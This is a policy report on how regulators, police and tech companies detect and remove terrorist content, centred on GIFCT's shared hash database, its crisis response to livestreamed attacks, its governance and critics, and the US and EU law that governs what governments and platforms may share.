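Referrals, orders and alerts all concern particular items. The British regulator, Ofcom, is going further and telling companies how to search for terrorist content themselves. Its *Statement* (2026), published on 16 November, recommends that service providers use hash matching to detect such content. On the same day the responsible minister, Ian Murray, laid the measures before Parliament. Murray's *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026) describes them as changes to four existing codes and a new code on technologies that search for illegal content. In early December 2026 the measures were still going through Parliament and had not taken effect.

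Ofcom's recommendations carry legal weight under the Online Safety Act 2023. The act requires companies to protect users from illegal content, and a company that follows Ofcom's codes counts as having met that duty. A company may choose another method, but it must be able to show that the method protects users. Most companies will probably find it easier to match hashes, for which they need a list. One obvious source is GIFCT, whose list the British government does not control.

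Ofcom can also issue a Technology Notice, which requires a particular company to deal with terrorist content where Ofcom considers this necessary and proportionate (Ofcom's annual report on the power, 2026). For terrorist content, the notice can require only officially accredited technology. In May 2026, Ofcom was still advising the government on minimum accuracy standards and favoured accreditation by audit, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). In June, it confirmed that large platforms should keep a dedicated channel for the police to share information during a crisis, as reported in Digital Watch's *Ofcom confirms platform crisis protocols under UK Online Safety Act*.

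Under the Online Safety Act 2021, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can order a service to remove extreme material, normally within 24 hours. This includes material that promotes terrorism or gives instruction in it. The commissioner can also require a company to explain what it does about such material, and in March 2024 sent notices requiring this to Google, Meta, WhatsApp, X, Telegram and Reddit. In February 2025 the commissioner fined Telegram almost A$1 million for answering months late.

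An Australian removal notice led to a dispute over whether one country can order content removed worldwide. In April 2024 a teenager stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed service in Sydney, and Australia's eSafety commissioner ordered X to remove copies of the footage. X hid them from users in Australia but refused to delete them worldwide. A federal court declined to extend a temporary order against the company, and the commissioner dropped the case in June. The EU regulation largely avoids this dispute because its orders apply only to access within the EU.

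### From a police referral to a shared hash

Governments cannot search GIFCT's database or add anything to it, but a member company can add hashes of content that a government has referred to it. Suppose a German officer finds an Islamic State poster on a member company's platform and refers the link through PERCI. A moderator agrees that the poster breaks the company's rules and removes it. The poster also fits the database's inclusion rules, so the company hashes it and adds the hash. A week later, another member company finds a match on its own platform and removes that copy, without having heard from the police.

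The first company can choose whether to act on a referral and whether to share a hash. A removal order requires it to take the content down, but it can still choose whether to share the hash. Other members would have trouble telling that a police officer had started the process, because the labels that GIFCT describes record the kind of content, the group and the attack, but not how the company came across the item.

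Europol and EU member states sent referrals to 99 hosting companies in 2025, but only 23 of GIFCT's members had connected to its shared hash database or were connecting to it. At least three-quarters of the companies that received a referral therefore could not have added a hash. X, one of GIFCT's founders, left that year, so referrals to X no longer feed into the database. GIFCT also takes links to terrorist content from Tech Against Terrorism. A link that Tech Against Terrorism's analysts have verified can reach GIFCT's members even if the company hosting the content doesn't belong to GIFCT.

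Mistakes can spread the same way. If an authority withdraws an order, the company that received it has to restore the content. But the regulation has no rule for a hash that the company has already shared, and other members can keep matching content against it until that company removes it from the database.

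## What happens when an attack is being filmed and shared?

Hashes, referrals and removal orders all depend on someone finding the content first. When an attacker livestreams a killing, viewers can copy the footage before any moderator or police officer has seen it. The arrangements for dealing with this were developed in response to the Christchurch attack of 15 March 2019.

### The Christchurch video

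The attacker in New Zealand streamed on Facebook for 17 minutes. Sonderby (2019), Facebook's deputy general counsel, wrote in *Update on New Zealand* that fewer than 200 people watched live and none reported the video. The first user report came 12 minutes after the stream ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police, by which time it had about 4,000 views. But before anyone alerted the company, a user on the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

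Over the next 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies, blocking more than 1.2 million at upload and taking down about 300,000 after people had posted them, according to its *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (2019). Hashing therefore stopped about four in five of the copies Facebook caught, though the figures don't show how many it missed. Screen recordings were harder to match, so the company also started comparing audio. More than 800 visually distinct versions went into GIFCT's database.

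For a day, people also uploaded the footage to YouTube as often as once a second, according to GZERO Media's *Jacinda Ardern on the Christchurch Call*. Ardern, then New Zealand's prime minister, came across it on social media when she picked up her phone to tell the public about the attack.

### What governments and companies promised

The Christchurch Call that followed is a voluntary agreement. Governments promised to enforce their laws against terrorist content, to address the social causes of extremism and to encourage news media not to amplify attackers' material. Companies promised to prevent uploads, expand the shared databases of hashes and links, offer appeals and publish figures regularly. For livestreams, they promised "immediate, effective measures", including identifying streams for real-time review. They also agreed to examine whether their algorithms steer users towards extremist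 content.

In the Christchurch Call, governments and companies jointly promised to help smaller platforms and develop a way of responding quickly after an attack. The Call sets no deadlines or penalties and does not define terrorist and violent extremist content, so for most of the promises it is hard to tell whether a company has kept them.

The promise of a rapid response was more concrete and produced results within months. The shared crisis plan of September 2019 set out exactly whom to contact after another such attack, according to Scoop's *Christchurch Call*. By then 48 countries had joined the Call. Twitter, now X, had also published a set of company pledges, including one to create a protocol for emerging attacks.

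By 2024, the Call had the support of 56 governments and 19 online service providers, including some AI developers. According to Scoop's *Joint Statement Of Christopher Luxon And Emmanuel Macron*, New Zealand stopped funding it in June of that year, and a new foundation funded by supporters and philanthropic donors took over. The foundation has since begun working with ROOST on open-source tools for detecting terrorist content. ROOST is a non-profit consortium formed by Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord.

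### The Buffalo attack

On 14 May 2022 a white supremacist killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and streamed the attack on Twitch. Twitch stopped the stream within two minutes, according to *The terrorism database big platforms rely on*, a New Public commentary from the following week. GIFCT activated the highest level of its incident procedure the same day, and its members quickly identified about 870 visually distinct images and videos.

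That is roughly as many versions as after Christchurch, where the stream ran for 17 minutes. The comparison is loose because the Christchurch figure counts only videos and GIFCT had more members by 2022. Still, cutting a stream early does little to stop copies once one viewer has recorded it.

New Public was mainly concerned about the sites outside GIFCT, which then had 18 members. Streamable, a video host that was not a member, appeared to have played a significant role in keeping the footage available, and journalists found it moving from one site to another. New Public also pointed out that GIFCT set no standard for how quickly a member should act on a match.

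But GIFCT members also hosted many of the copies. *Digital Threat Report*, Squire's study for the Southern Poverty Law Center, a US civil rights group, used commercial matching software to search more than 20 platforms for videos of the Buffalo attack. Of the videos it found from the first five days, 61 per cent were on Twitter, a founding member of GIFCT. The software did not cover Telegram or sites that specialise in gore, so the figure can't show whether members or non-members hosted more. It also counts posts regardless of how long they stayed up.

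Both accounts come from outside the companies, and neither measures how long members took to act on a match. After the attack, the New York Attorney General's office issued a report that, according to Squire, suggested that web hosts and domain registrars should refuse to serve sites that leave such videos up. This could affect sites that have no interest in joining GIFCT.

The attacker had reportedly kept a planning journal on Discord, a GIFCT member, until just before the attack. The journal was separate from the footage that members were hashing. GIFCT created a category for this kind of online activity by attackers when it later revised its incident procedure.

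### How the Incident Response Framework works now

GIFCT announced its revised Incident Response Framework on 24 September 2025, after a review that raised concerns about AI-generated content around attacks and about people who radicalise themselves (GIFCT, 2025). GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework* describes three types of activation, none ranked above the others.

| Type | When GIFCT uses it | What members share |
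|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator Content Incident | The attacker or an accomplice produced footage of the attack, and it is circulating online | Hashes of the footage, and information about the attack |
| Digital Footprint Incident | The attacker had a significant online presence but produced no media during the attack | Information about the attacker's online activity and tactics |
| Incident Advisory | The facts are very unclear, or the event has no obvious end | Updates as the facts emerge; GIFCT can switch to another type later |

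GIFCT responded to an attack in Evergreen, Colorado, in September 2025 with a Digital Footprint Incident, and to an attack in Sydney that December with an Incident Advisory. Only a Perpetrator Content Incident allows hashes of attack footage to be added to GIFCT's hash-sharing database. This category typically covers a livestream of a murder or attempted murder. An AI-generated scene from a supporter fits it less well, because neither the attacker nor an accomplice made the scene.

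GIFCT's Operating Board must approve activating the Perpetrator Content Incident procedure, with the executive director taking part if needed. The board consists of founding companies and members that the other companies elect, so companies make the decision. GIFCT then reviews the footage and tells its members and the governments concerned that it is circulating. Afterwards it holds debriefings to tell officials and civil society groups why it activated the procedure and what members did.

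GIFCT also consults governments during the other types of activation, but it promises these debriefings only for a Perpetrator Content Incident. After every activation, members receive an intelligence bulletin covering the attack, the ideology behind it and anything their moderators can use.

Most exchanges between members do not lead to an activation. In 2025, members alerted one another to 113 violent incidents, and GIFCT activated the framework for 14 of them, or about one in eight.

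### The San Diego attack, hour by hour

On 18 May 2026, two teenagers attacked the Islamic Center of San Diego. They killed a security guard and two other men, then died in a vehicle nearby. The guard had exchanged fire with them and started a lockdown that helped protect 140 children, according to the Associated Press's *Teen charged for recording livestream of San Diego mosque shooting* (2026).

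The San Diego attackers filmed themselves on a video call on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, according to CBS News' *Several people watched San Diego attack live on video calls, recordings show*. They therefore had no public channel that a platform could cut off. A viewer on the call appears to have pointed a second phone at the screen so that someone on Discord could watch, and that person recorded it. A third person, who was messaging the one recording, urged them to get the first viewer to call the police. It is unclear whether anyone did.

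The timeline below is in US Eastern time. The times of the two calls to police come from The Nightly's *San Diego shooting*, and the rest come from GIFCT's public updates (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 May, 12:42 p.m. | The mother of one attacker tells police that her son is suicidal and missing, along with guns and her car |
| 18 May, 2:34 p.m. | Police receive a report of an active shooter |
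| 19 May, 11:18 a.m. | GIFCT activates a Perpetrator Content Incident and alerts its members and the US government |
| 19 May, 11:51 a.m. | GIFCT announces the activation publicly |
| 21 May, 8:57 a.m. | GIFCT ends the activation |
| 21 May, 10:35 a.m. | GIFCT publishes a summary |

The activation came about 21 hours after the shooting was reported. GIFCT has not said when the footage first became public, so the delay does not show how quickly it reacted. The recording may have taken hours to spread beyond the people on the calls. Before the activation, GIFCT was already exchanging information with its members, who could also block copies on their own services. But if the footage was circulating widely by that evening, members went a long time without one another's hashes.

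Over almost 46 hours, members added about 110 visually distinct items to the database. GIFCT then ended the activation, citing the time elapsed and members' reports on attempts to upload new versions. Members could still add hashes afterwards. Recordings also reached gore sites that admirers of mass shooters visit, and a company's membership of GIFCT does not remove copies there.

Other activations in 2026 involved much less material. Members added six items in about 34 hours after an attack in Montreal in June, according to GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2026). After an attack in Schongau, Germany, in July, GIFCT counted four in about 23 hours. These are the numbers of versions members identified. GIFCT has not published the number of copies they blocked, the most useful figure in Facebook's account of Christchurch.

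The San Diego attackers had hoped to emulate earlier killers. In *San Diego mosque attackers shared video of shooting, writings citing racist ideology*, Ash, Bordeaux and colleagues describe a 75-page document, apparently by the two attackers, that expresses admiration for the Christchurch attacker. Discord said it had preserved information about the attack and given it to law enforcement. In August, a grand jury in North Carolina indicted a 17-year-old girl for murder by aiding and abetting. The Associated Press reported she had recorded the livestream and circulated the attackers' writings.

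### More activations, and more footage

GIFCT activated the framework 35 times from 2019 to the end of 2025, and its *Incident Response Activity* lists another 28 activations in 2026, up to 10 November. The last column below counts only activations, under either the old names or the new one, that let members share hashes of an attacker's footage.

| Year | All activations | Activations for attackers' footage |
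|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 2 |
| 2020 | 1 | 1 |
| 2021 | 3 | 0 |
| 2022 | 7 | 3 |
| 2023 | 3 | 1 |
| 2024 | 5 | 4 |
| 2025 | 14 | 2 |
| 2026, to 10 November | 28 | 10 |

The 2026 total is a record, as GIFCT told its members in November, but this is partly because the new framework has a wider scope. Eleven of the 28 activations were Incident Advisories and seven were Digital Footprint Incidents. The last column better indicates how often attackers film themselves, because the test for including their footage has changed less.

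That number also rose sharply, with ten such activations in 2026 against 13 in the previous seven years combined. Six of the ten came between 14 September and 21 October. The United States accounted for six of the earlier 13 but only one of the ten in 2026, which also included attacks in Croatia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Romania and South Africa. GIFCT has more than twice as many members as in 2022, and they may be finding footage that the smaller group would have missed. That could explain some of the rise, but probably not the cluster in September and October.

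### The EU Crisis Protocol and its counterparts

The EU Crisis Protocol covers the same kind of emergency as GIFCT's framework and is also voluntary, but public authorities take part directly and Europol coordinates the response. Under GIFCT's framework, the companies decide whether to activate a Perpetrator Content Incident and then inform the government concerned. MFAT, New Zealand's foreign ministry, describes the EU, GIFCT and Christchurch Call protocols as an interlinking communications network, so an alert under one can reach people working under the others.

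New Zealand also has a three-level national procedure that connects to all of them. According to the Department of Internal Affairs' *How NZ responds to online crises*, an online crisis involves seriously harmful content that has spread widely and is likely to cause significant harm to New Zealanders. It does not matter who made the content, so a bystander's video of a massacre could trigger this procedure without qualifying as a Perpetrator Content Incident.

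During a crisis, an EU authority can also send removal orders, which give governments some power over companies outside GIFCT. But an officer has to find each copy and issue an order for it, and Facebook alone removed about 300,000 copies of the Christchurch video in a day, not counting those it blocked at upload. With that many copies, governments depend on the companies to do the matching.

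## Who controls the shared lists, and who checks them?

The companies that check footage against the shared database after an attack also govern it. Outsiders advise GIFCT on how to run the database but cannot inspect its contents.

### The board and its money

GIFCT's Operating Board provides the organisation's operating budget, oversees its work and has a say in which companies join. According to GIFCT's *Governance*, Meta, Microsoft and YouTube sit on the board as founders, and the membership elects up to two other members for one-year terms. In 2026, Discord and Twitch hold the elected seats and Meta chairs the board.

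Before 2026 the founders governed alone. They revised the bylaws in 2024, and in GIFCT's *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report 2024 and Forward Plan for 2025* (2025) the outside advisers looked forward to a board of five to seven companies, at least one of them small. Neither Discord nor Twitch, which hold the existing elected seats, is small, and Twitch belongs to Amazon. In November 2026 GIFCT was opening one more elected seat. Once a company fills it, the founders will hold three of the six seats.

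GIFCT received $3.76 million from members and outside donors in 2025 and spent $3.24 million. The largest item was support for members, at $1.23 million. GIFCT spent a combined $215,588 on the hash database and incident response, less than 7 per cent of its spending. The whole system costs far more because members pay for their own engineers and moderators, but GIFCT itself has little money to check what members add to the database.

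GIFCT made membership dues compulsory in 2025, with the amount depending on a company's tier, because it wanted a more sustainable and equitable way to pay for its work. It publishes one total for all contributions, so outsiders cannot tell how much it still depends on the three founders.

X, the fourth founder (then called Twitter), ended its membership in 2025. GIFCT says X left to concentrate on its own trust and safety work. The advisers were already complaining in March 2025 that X's departure had shrunk the board. X was a significant member, since most of the early Buffalo videos that Squire found were on Twitter. By leaving, X lost access to the database and was no longer bound by GIFCT's membership conditions, which GIFCT can set only for companies that want to belong.

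### What members promise

A company must meet six criteria to join. Most concern what it publishes, so they are easy to check from documents.

| Criterion | What GIFCT asks for | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on terrorist or violent extremist activity | A public policy that says so | The policy, but not how consistently moderators apply it |
| Handling of user reports and appeals | An explanation of how users can report content and appeal | That the procedure exists, but seldom how well it works |
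| Interest in technical solutions | An account of the automated tools in use, or interest in the database | Little beyond the company's own description |
| Regular transparency reports | General numbers of takedowns | The published totals, but not the cases behind them |
| Respect for human rights | A public commitment that refers to the UN's principles for business | The commitment, but not whether decisions follow it |
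| Support for civil society groups that challenge extremism | An account of how the company seeks to work with them | Whether the groups confirm it |

For the fourth criterion, GIFCT asks only for takedown numbers "in general", so a company can meet it without reporting how much terrorist content it removed or how often a shared hash led to a removal.

The criteria have nevertheless changed what some companies publish. While working with GIFCT's membership staff in 2025, six platforms made a public commitment to human rights and three published their first transparency reports. These gains are modest, but users of those three platforms can now see some figures.

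GIFCT has also been taking over the vetting of applicants. A partner organisation used to run the membership programme, and Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy, helped with human rights reviews of five companies in 2025. From 2026 GIFCT does the human rights work itself. This probably lets its staff help applicants more quickly and consistently. But GIFCT collects dues from the companies it admits and counts a growing membership among its achievements, so it has a reason to be lenient that an outside reviewer would not have.

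The advisers wanted admission criteria that companies with few resources could meet, but they were unimpressed by some of the growth in membership. Seven companies joined in 2024, but the advisers said that many members were subsidiaries of other companies and that the newcomers were not platforms with much terrorist content. They accepted that many of the riskier platforms may not want to join.

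Members that use the database must also sign the information-sharing agreement and follow the database's code of conduct. Outsiders can read the code, but each company's compliance is visible mainly to that company.

### The advisory committee

The Independent Advisory Committee (IAC) has been GIFCT's main standing source of outside scrutiny. It meets at least four times a year, ahead of board meetings, and writes an annual report on GIFCT's performance and priorities. Under GIFCT's *IAC Terms of Reference* (2026), the board must respond formally to the committee's recommendations. The committee's chair cannot come from a member company or a government, and sits on the board without a vote.

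At least 60 per cent of the committee must be non-governmental. Governments can take part only if they belong to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that have pledged to support human rights online. In 2020, Human Rights Watch and other groups had objected to seating governments on the committee at all, because they feared that officials would use it to press for removals that the law did not require.

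The committee has fallen short of the 60 per cent. Its report on 2024 listed ten civil society members, eight governments and two international organisations, so half were non-governmental. In August 2026 it had ten civil society members besides the chair, six governments, the European Commission and a UN counter-terrorism body. Counting the chair, 11 of the 19 members, or 58 per cent, were non-governmental. The governments were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The United States was not among them, although all five companies on the board are American.

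GIFCT pays the chair and employs the committee's secretariat, which the chair helps to manage. Other members normally cannot seek GIFCT funding, and they must stand aside when a discussion affects their own financial interests. The current chair, Jonathan Russell of the Violence Prevention Network, previously worked on terrorism prevention at Meta, as GIFCT (2025) noted when it appointed him. Because of that experience, he will know which questions to ask a platform, but he is also less of an outsider than most of the committee.

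The committee's influence depends largely on persuasion, because the board and GIFCT may ignore its advice as long as they give reasons. In its first formal annual report (GIFCT, 2024), the committee described difficulties in its relationship with both. It made 31 recommendations for 2024 and later credited GIFCT with progress on many of them. For 2025 it cut its list to three priorities, partly to build trust with the board. The difficulties had not gone away by the end of that year, when Russell wrote that the committee was unanimous in wanting more dynamic and collaborative exchanges with GIFCT and the board.

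It is also unclear how far the committee was supposed to scrutinise individual companies. GIFCT's recruitment notice, *Membership, Independent Advisory Committee*, says the committee will evaluate whether GIFCT members keep their commitments. The terms of reference do not include this duty and provide only for advice on the membership criteria. Neither document gives the committee access to the hashes or to the content behind them. A committee that meets quarterly and sees summaries of board minutes can judge GIFCT's strategy reasonably well, but not whether a particular image belongs in the database.

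GIFCT is now replacing this arrangement. On 2 October 2026, GIFCT and its board announced a change in how the organisation works with outsiders, and on 18 November they presented a new Independent Advisory Council, as listed in GIFCT's *News*. GIFCT says it wants a "more flexible, integrated, and expertise-driven model". Closer integration would meet the committee's request for better exchanges, but it could also make the advisers more dependent on the organisation they advise. Much depends on whether the council keeps three of the committee's rules: the non-governmental majority, the public annual report and the board's duty to reply. Without the report and the duty to reply, outsiders would find it hard to see when the board had rejected advice.

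### The human rights assessment of 2021

In 2021, a year after it became independent, GIFCT had BSR assess its effects on human rights. BSR based the assessment on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which distinguish a state's duty to protect people's rights from a company's responsibility to respect them. Both apply to GIFCT because companies run it and governments take part in its work.

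An assessment under these principles starts with the people an activity might harm. The assessor asks how grave each harm would be, how many people it would affect and how hard it would be to undo, and gives priority to the worst. For a shared hash database, the assessor has to count both the harm to a victim's family when footage of a killing keeps spreading and the harm to a journalist or a human rights archive when a platform deletes lawful material about the same killing.

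GIFCT followed the assessment with a human rights policy, which it updated in 2026, according to *Bridging Sectors* (Fink and Lebsack, 2026). Fink is GIFCT's executive director. BSR had also recommended a board that included members other than the founders. That took much longer, and the first elected companies took their seats in 2026, almost five years later. GIFCT already required members to make a public commitment to human rights, and in 2025 it worked with BSR on training sessions and a booklet to help them put that commitment into practice.

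GIFCT says it is still carrying out the recommendations, and its report on 2025 does not list the ones it has completed. The policy and the wider board are easy to verify, but it is much harder to establish whether moderators at 44 companies make better decisions as a result. BSR would not be the ideal firm to assess this because it later worked for GIFCT.

### The "content cartels" argument

The best-known criticism of GIFCT comes from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, whose paper *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020) compares platforms that decide together what people may post with companies that fix prices together. When platforms decide separately, a person whose post one of them wrongly removes can try another, but when they share a list, other services may repeat the mistake. Small companies that lack the resources to judge each item are likely to adopt the judgement of the largest. Shared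 lists also give governments a single place to apply pressure, and the public cannot see who made the decision.

Douek did not oppose all cooperation, but worried that platforms would extend it from one kind of content to the next before anyone had settled how to hold them to account.

GIFCT replies that members remain free to ignore a match. X's exit supports this up to a point, because a cartel in the strict sense would have some way to punish a large company for leaving. But companies may still hardly ever disagree with the database, and the reply is more convincing for YouTube, which has the staff to review matches, than for a file-sharing site with two moderators.

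GIFCT does not publish how often members find a match, review it and leave the content up. Douek's comparison would be much weaker if they did so fairly often, for instance because their rules were narrower or the upload was a news report, but if they almost never did, a match would in practice determine what they removed.

### Audit, notice and appeal

Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation in the United States, have focused on the lack of remedies. No independent body regularly checks the hashes. Users may never learn that a platform removed their post because of another company's hash, and they must appeal to each platform separately.

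Suppose a supporter of the Islamic State posts a clip from a human rights group's documentary, and company A adds its hash to the shared database without realising where the clip came from. Companies B and C then find matches in the group's own uploads and remove them. The group appeals to company B, which restores the clip and can record its disagreement in the database. Company A may then review and delete its hash, but it does not have to. The group must appeal separately to company C, and it has no way of knowing that the error began with company A.

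GIFCT requires every member to offer appeals, which some platforms would not otherwise do. START, an outside organization, reviewed the database in 2024, but this was a single review rather than a standing audit. Members can also give feedback on hashes, though few hashes have any. GIFCT lists reasons why members remove hashes, including feedback and a change in how terrorist groups use the content, but it does not say how many they removed because the original decision to add them was wrong.

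An audit could be inexpensive. Reviewers could estimate the share of wrong entries to within about three percentage points by checking a random sample of 1,000 of the 408,000 distinct items. At five minutes an item, this would take one person about 83 hours.

The harder problem is that reviewers would need to see the originals. GIFCT stores only hashes, and member companies delete the underlying content when their retention periods end, to comply with privacy law. GIFCT describes withdrawing the hash at that point as optional. If a hash stays, it may be impossible to show what the original was. An auditor could check recent entries if members agreed in advance to keep a sample of the originals and let the auditor view them.

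These weaknesses drew wider attention in February 2022, when adult performers sued Meta and the owner of OnlyFans, a subscription site, in a federal court in California. They alleged that OnlyFans had bribed Meta employees to put performers who promoted rival sites on a terrorist list, and that GIFCT's database had then spread the false entries to other platforms. The companies denied it, and GIFCT said it knew of no evidence for the claim. In November 2022 the judge declined to dismiss the case. At that early stage, a court asks whether the claims would be valid if the allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish that anyone had paid a bribe.

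The performers could not look up their own pictures in the database, although such a check is technically easy. Anyone who has an image can compute its PDQ hash, so GIFCT could compare an image with the database on request and tell the person whether it matched. But supporters of terrorist groups could use the service to find out which altered copies would not match. GIFCT could reduce that risk by having a staff member look at the image first and answering only people who can show that it is their own.

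### Bias towards Islamist material

Critics also argue that GIFCT treats jihadist violence as terrorism more readily than other political violence. The 2021 figures support them, since nearly all the items in the database related to UN-listed entities, and GIFCT relied on the part of the UN list that covers jihadist groups. A Muslim user who posts news or commentary about those groups therefore runs a greater risk of a mistaken match than someone who writes about far-right violence. The bias also leaves more far-right propaganda out of the database.

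GIFCT's answer is the wider criteria it adopted after 2021, which allow content to qualify because of the behaviour involved, whatever the ideology. Members have made some use of these criteria. Three far-right attacks, in Christchurch, Halle and Buffalo, account for about 56 per cent of the hashes labelled with the name of an attack, but those hashes make up only about 7 per cent of the whole database.

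In March 2025, more than two years after GIFCT published the new criteria, the advisory committee suggested that GIFCT reconsider the scope of the database beyond the UN's listings and consult human rights groups about it. GIFCT's report on 2025 breaks down the hashes by behaviour and by attack, but not by ideology or group, so readers can no longer tell what share relates to UN-listed entities. If GIFCT published that share, anyone could compare it with the figure for 2021.

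A more even database would not necessarily mirror the number of attacks by each movement. Jihadist groups with media offices produce far more official video than a lone attacker, so some imbalance is to be expected. Imbalance would be harder to justify if members treated similar content differently, for example by hashing a jihadist's poster praising a killer but ignoring a neo-Nazi's. To detect that, an auditor would again have to look at the content, including material members had decided not to hash.

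### Oversight of threat indicators

The need for outside checks will grow as members share more than hashes. In 2025, investigators from member companies concluded that hashes were not enough because the people they were tracking moved between services. GIFCT drew up an Information Sharing Non-Disclosure Agreement for exchanging threat indicators, which it calls signals, and expected companies to adopt it in 2026. Fink and Lebsack argue that attackers increasingly mix ideologies and belong to no organisation, so patterns of behaviour can be more informative than a group's name.

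There is good reason to share threat indicators, but they pose different risks to users than hashes do. A hash identifies a file, whereas a threat indicator may identify an account and therefore a person. If one company wrongly flags an account and others act on the warning, its owner could lose several accounts at once, and the companies' confidentiality agreement would make the source of the error harder to trace. GIFCT has promised "appropriate guardrails" and says it will consult partners with human rights expertise. A useful guardrail would require companies to find evidence on their own service before acting against a user, and to tell the other companies when a warning turns out to be wrong.

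## What does the law allow governments and companies to pass to each other?

Warnings that name an account, officials' requests to take down a post, and companies' messages to the police about what a user wrote all raise legal questions that sharing a hash mostly avoids. US law matters a great deal because all five companies on GIFCT's board are American, as are the best-known AI developers. EU law also applies to any of them that offers services in Europe.

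### When a request becomes a threat

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects much terrorist propaganda. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish someone for advocating violence only if they intend to cause imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. A manifesto praising a past attack usually does not meet that test, although making propaganda under the direction of a listed foreign terrorist group can be a crime. US officials can ask a platform to delete the manifesto but generally cannot order it to. Two Supreme Court cases in 2024 concerned how much pressure officials may put on private companies.

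Maria Vullo, the defendant in *NRA v. Vullo*, was New York's financial regulator and oversaw insurers that did business with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that after a school shooting in 2018 she told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that her agency would be less interested in their other violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. The Court said officials may criticise speech and try to persuade a company not to associate with it, but may not "coerce a private party to punish or suppress disfavored speech" (quoted in NRA, 2025). To tell persuasion from coercion, it considered Vullo's power over the insurers, the wording of her requests, whether the insurers took them as threats and whether she mentioned consequences.

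The NRA has gained little from the ruling. The Second Circuit's *NRA v. Vullo Opinion* (2025) granted Vullo qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless the law was already clear when they acted. In February 2026 the Supreme Court refused to review that decision, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. Officials who did the same today would have a harder time claiming immunity, because the Court has now spelled out the rule.

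*Murthy v. Missouri* was closer to the subject of terrorist content, since it concerned officials who contacted social media companies. Missouri, Louisiana and five individuals sued, alleging that federal agencies had pressed platforms to suppress posts, many of them about COVID-19. The Court ruled six to three that they had no standing to sue, because they had not shown that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own rules, was likely to harm them in future. It therefore did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment.

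The parties settled in March 2026 with a consent decree, a court order that both sides agree to. For ten years it bars the Surgeon General's office and two other federal agencies from threatening five major platforms to make them suppress protected speech, according to Particle News' *Judge Approves 10-Year Decree Curbing Federal Pressure on Social Media*. The decree covers only the plaintiffs' accounts, and the agencies can still share information with the platforms. The Justice Department (2026) noted a lower court's finding that officials probably caused platforms to remove some of the plaintiffs. But the decree contains no finding or admission that a "censorship regime" existed, as DiResta (2026) stressed in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish*.

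The decree changes little for counter-terrorism. The FBI is not among the three agencies, and the government keeps its authority over crimes and threats to national security, according to Particle News' *Federal Consent Decree Bars Three Agencies From Coercing Major Platforms*. Under *Vullo*, which matters more, an FBI agent can send a company a link, explain why the post looks dangerous and leave the decision to the company. An agent who brings up a pending antitrust case in the same conversation has probably moved from persuasion to coercion. European police, by contrast, can fall back on a lawful order under the EU regulation if a company declines a referral.

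*Murthy* makes improper pressure hard to challenge in court, and hash sharing makes it harder still. An official's threatening call might lead one company to remove a post and share its hash. If another platform then removes a user's copy of the post, that user would have to connect the removal to a call they may not know about.

### When a company's scan becomes a police search

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. A platform can scan what its users upload and tell the police what it finds, unless it is acting as the government's agent. Courts look mainly at whether the government encouraged or knew of the search and whether the company had its own reasons for it. The leading cases concern child abuse images, which companies detect by matching hashes, as they do with terrorist content.

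In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter matched one of four images attached to an email. AOL forwarded the email to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that receives such reports under federal law, and an analyst there opened the email and all four images. The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC was a governmental entity, or at least the government's agent, because Congress had given it duties and powers that private bodies lack. The court found that the analyst had conducted a government search by opening more than the image AOL's filter had matched. The prosecution could still use the evidence because the courts accepted that the analyst had acted in good faith.

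*United States v. Wilson* (2021) concerned whether police need a warrant to open files that a company has reported on the basis of an automated match. Google's system recognised four images in Wilson's email as copies of images its staff had seen before, and Google reported them without anyone looking at his copies. An officer in San Diego then opened them without a warrant. The appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, ruled the evidence inadmissible because opening the images told the officer more than Google had learned from the match. Appeals courts for the Fifth and Sixth Circuits had accepted similar police searches, so whether police need a warrant depends on where the prosecution takes place.

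Neither court treated the company's own scan as a government search. If Congress required companies to scan for terrorist content, a defendant could argue that the company had searched on the state's behalf without a warrant, and a judge might exclude the evidence. American companies and prosecutors therefore have a reason to keep scanning voluntary. The same risk is a reason to keep governments out of GIFCT's database. GIFCT, unlike NCMEC, has no duties under federal law. A court would be more likely to see it as a government agent if officials chose the hashes.

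After *Wilson*, it also matters whether a moderator looks at a match before the company reports it. If company B reports a user solely because a file matches company A's hash, an officer in California should get a warrant before opening the file. If company B's moderator has already viewed the file, the officer can generally view it without a warrant, because the officer will see only what the company has already seen.

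### What a company may tell the police, and what it must

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that carry or store people's communications from disclosing the contents. Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, describe Congress's list of exceptions as exhaustive. One exception covers warrants. Another covers emergencies, and allows a company to disclose a user's messages but does not require it to.

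EU law requires companies to share some information, under Article 14(5) of the 2021 regulation on terrorist content and Article 18 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's general law on online services. Article 18 covers a wider range of crimes. The wording of the US exception below comes from *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026).

| Rule | Words that trigger it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| US Stored Communications Act, emergency exception | "emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person" | The company may disclose contents to the authorities if it believes in good faith that they need them without delay |
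| Regulation (EU) 2021/784, Article 14(5) | "terrorist content involving an imminent threat to life" | The company must promptly inform the authorities |
| DSA, Article 18 | "suspicion that a criminal offence involving a threat to the life or safety" of someone has happened or is likely to | The company must promptly inform the authorities and give them all relevant information it has |

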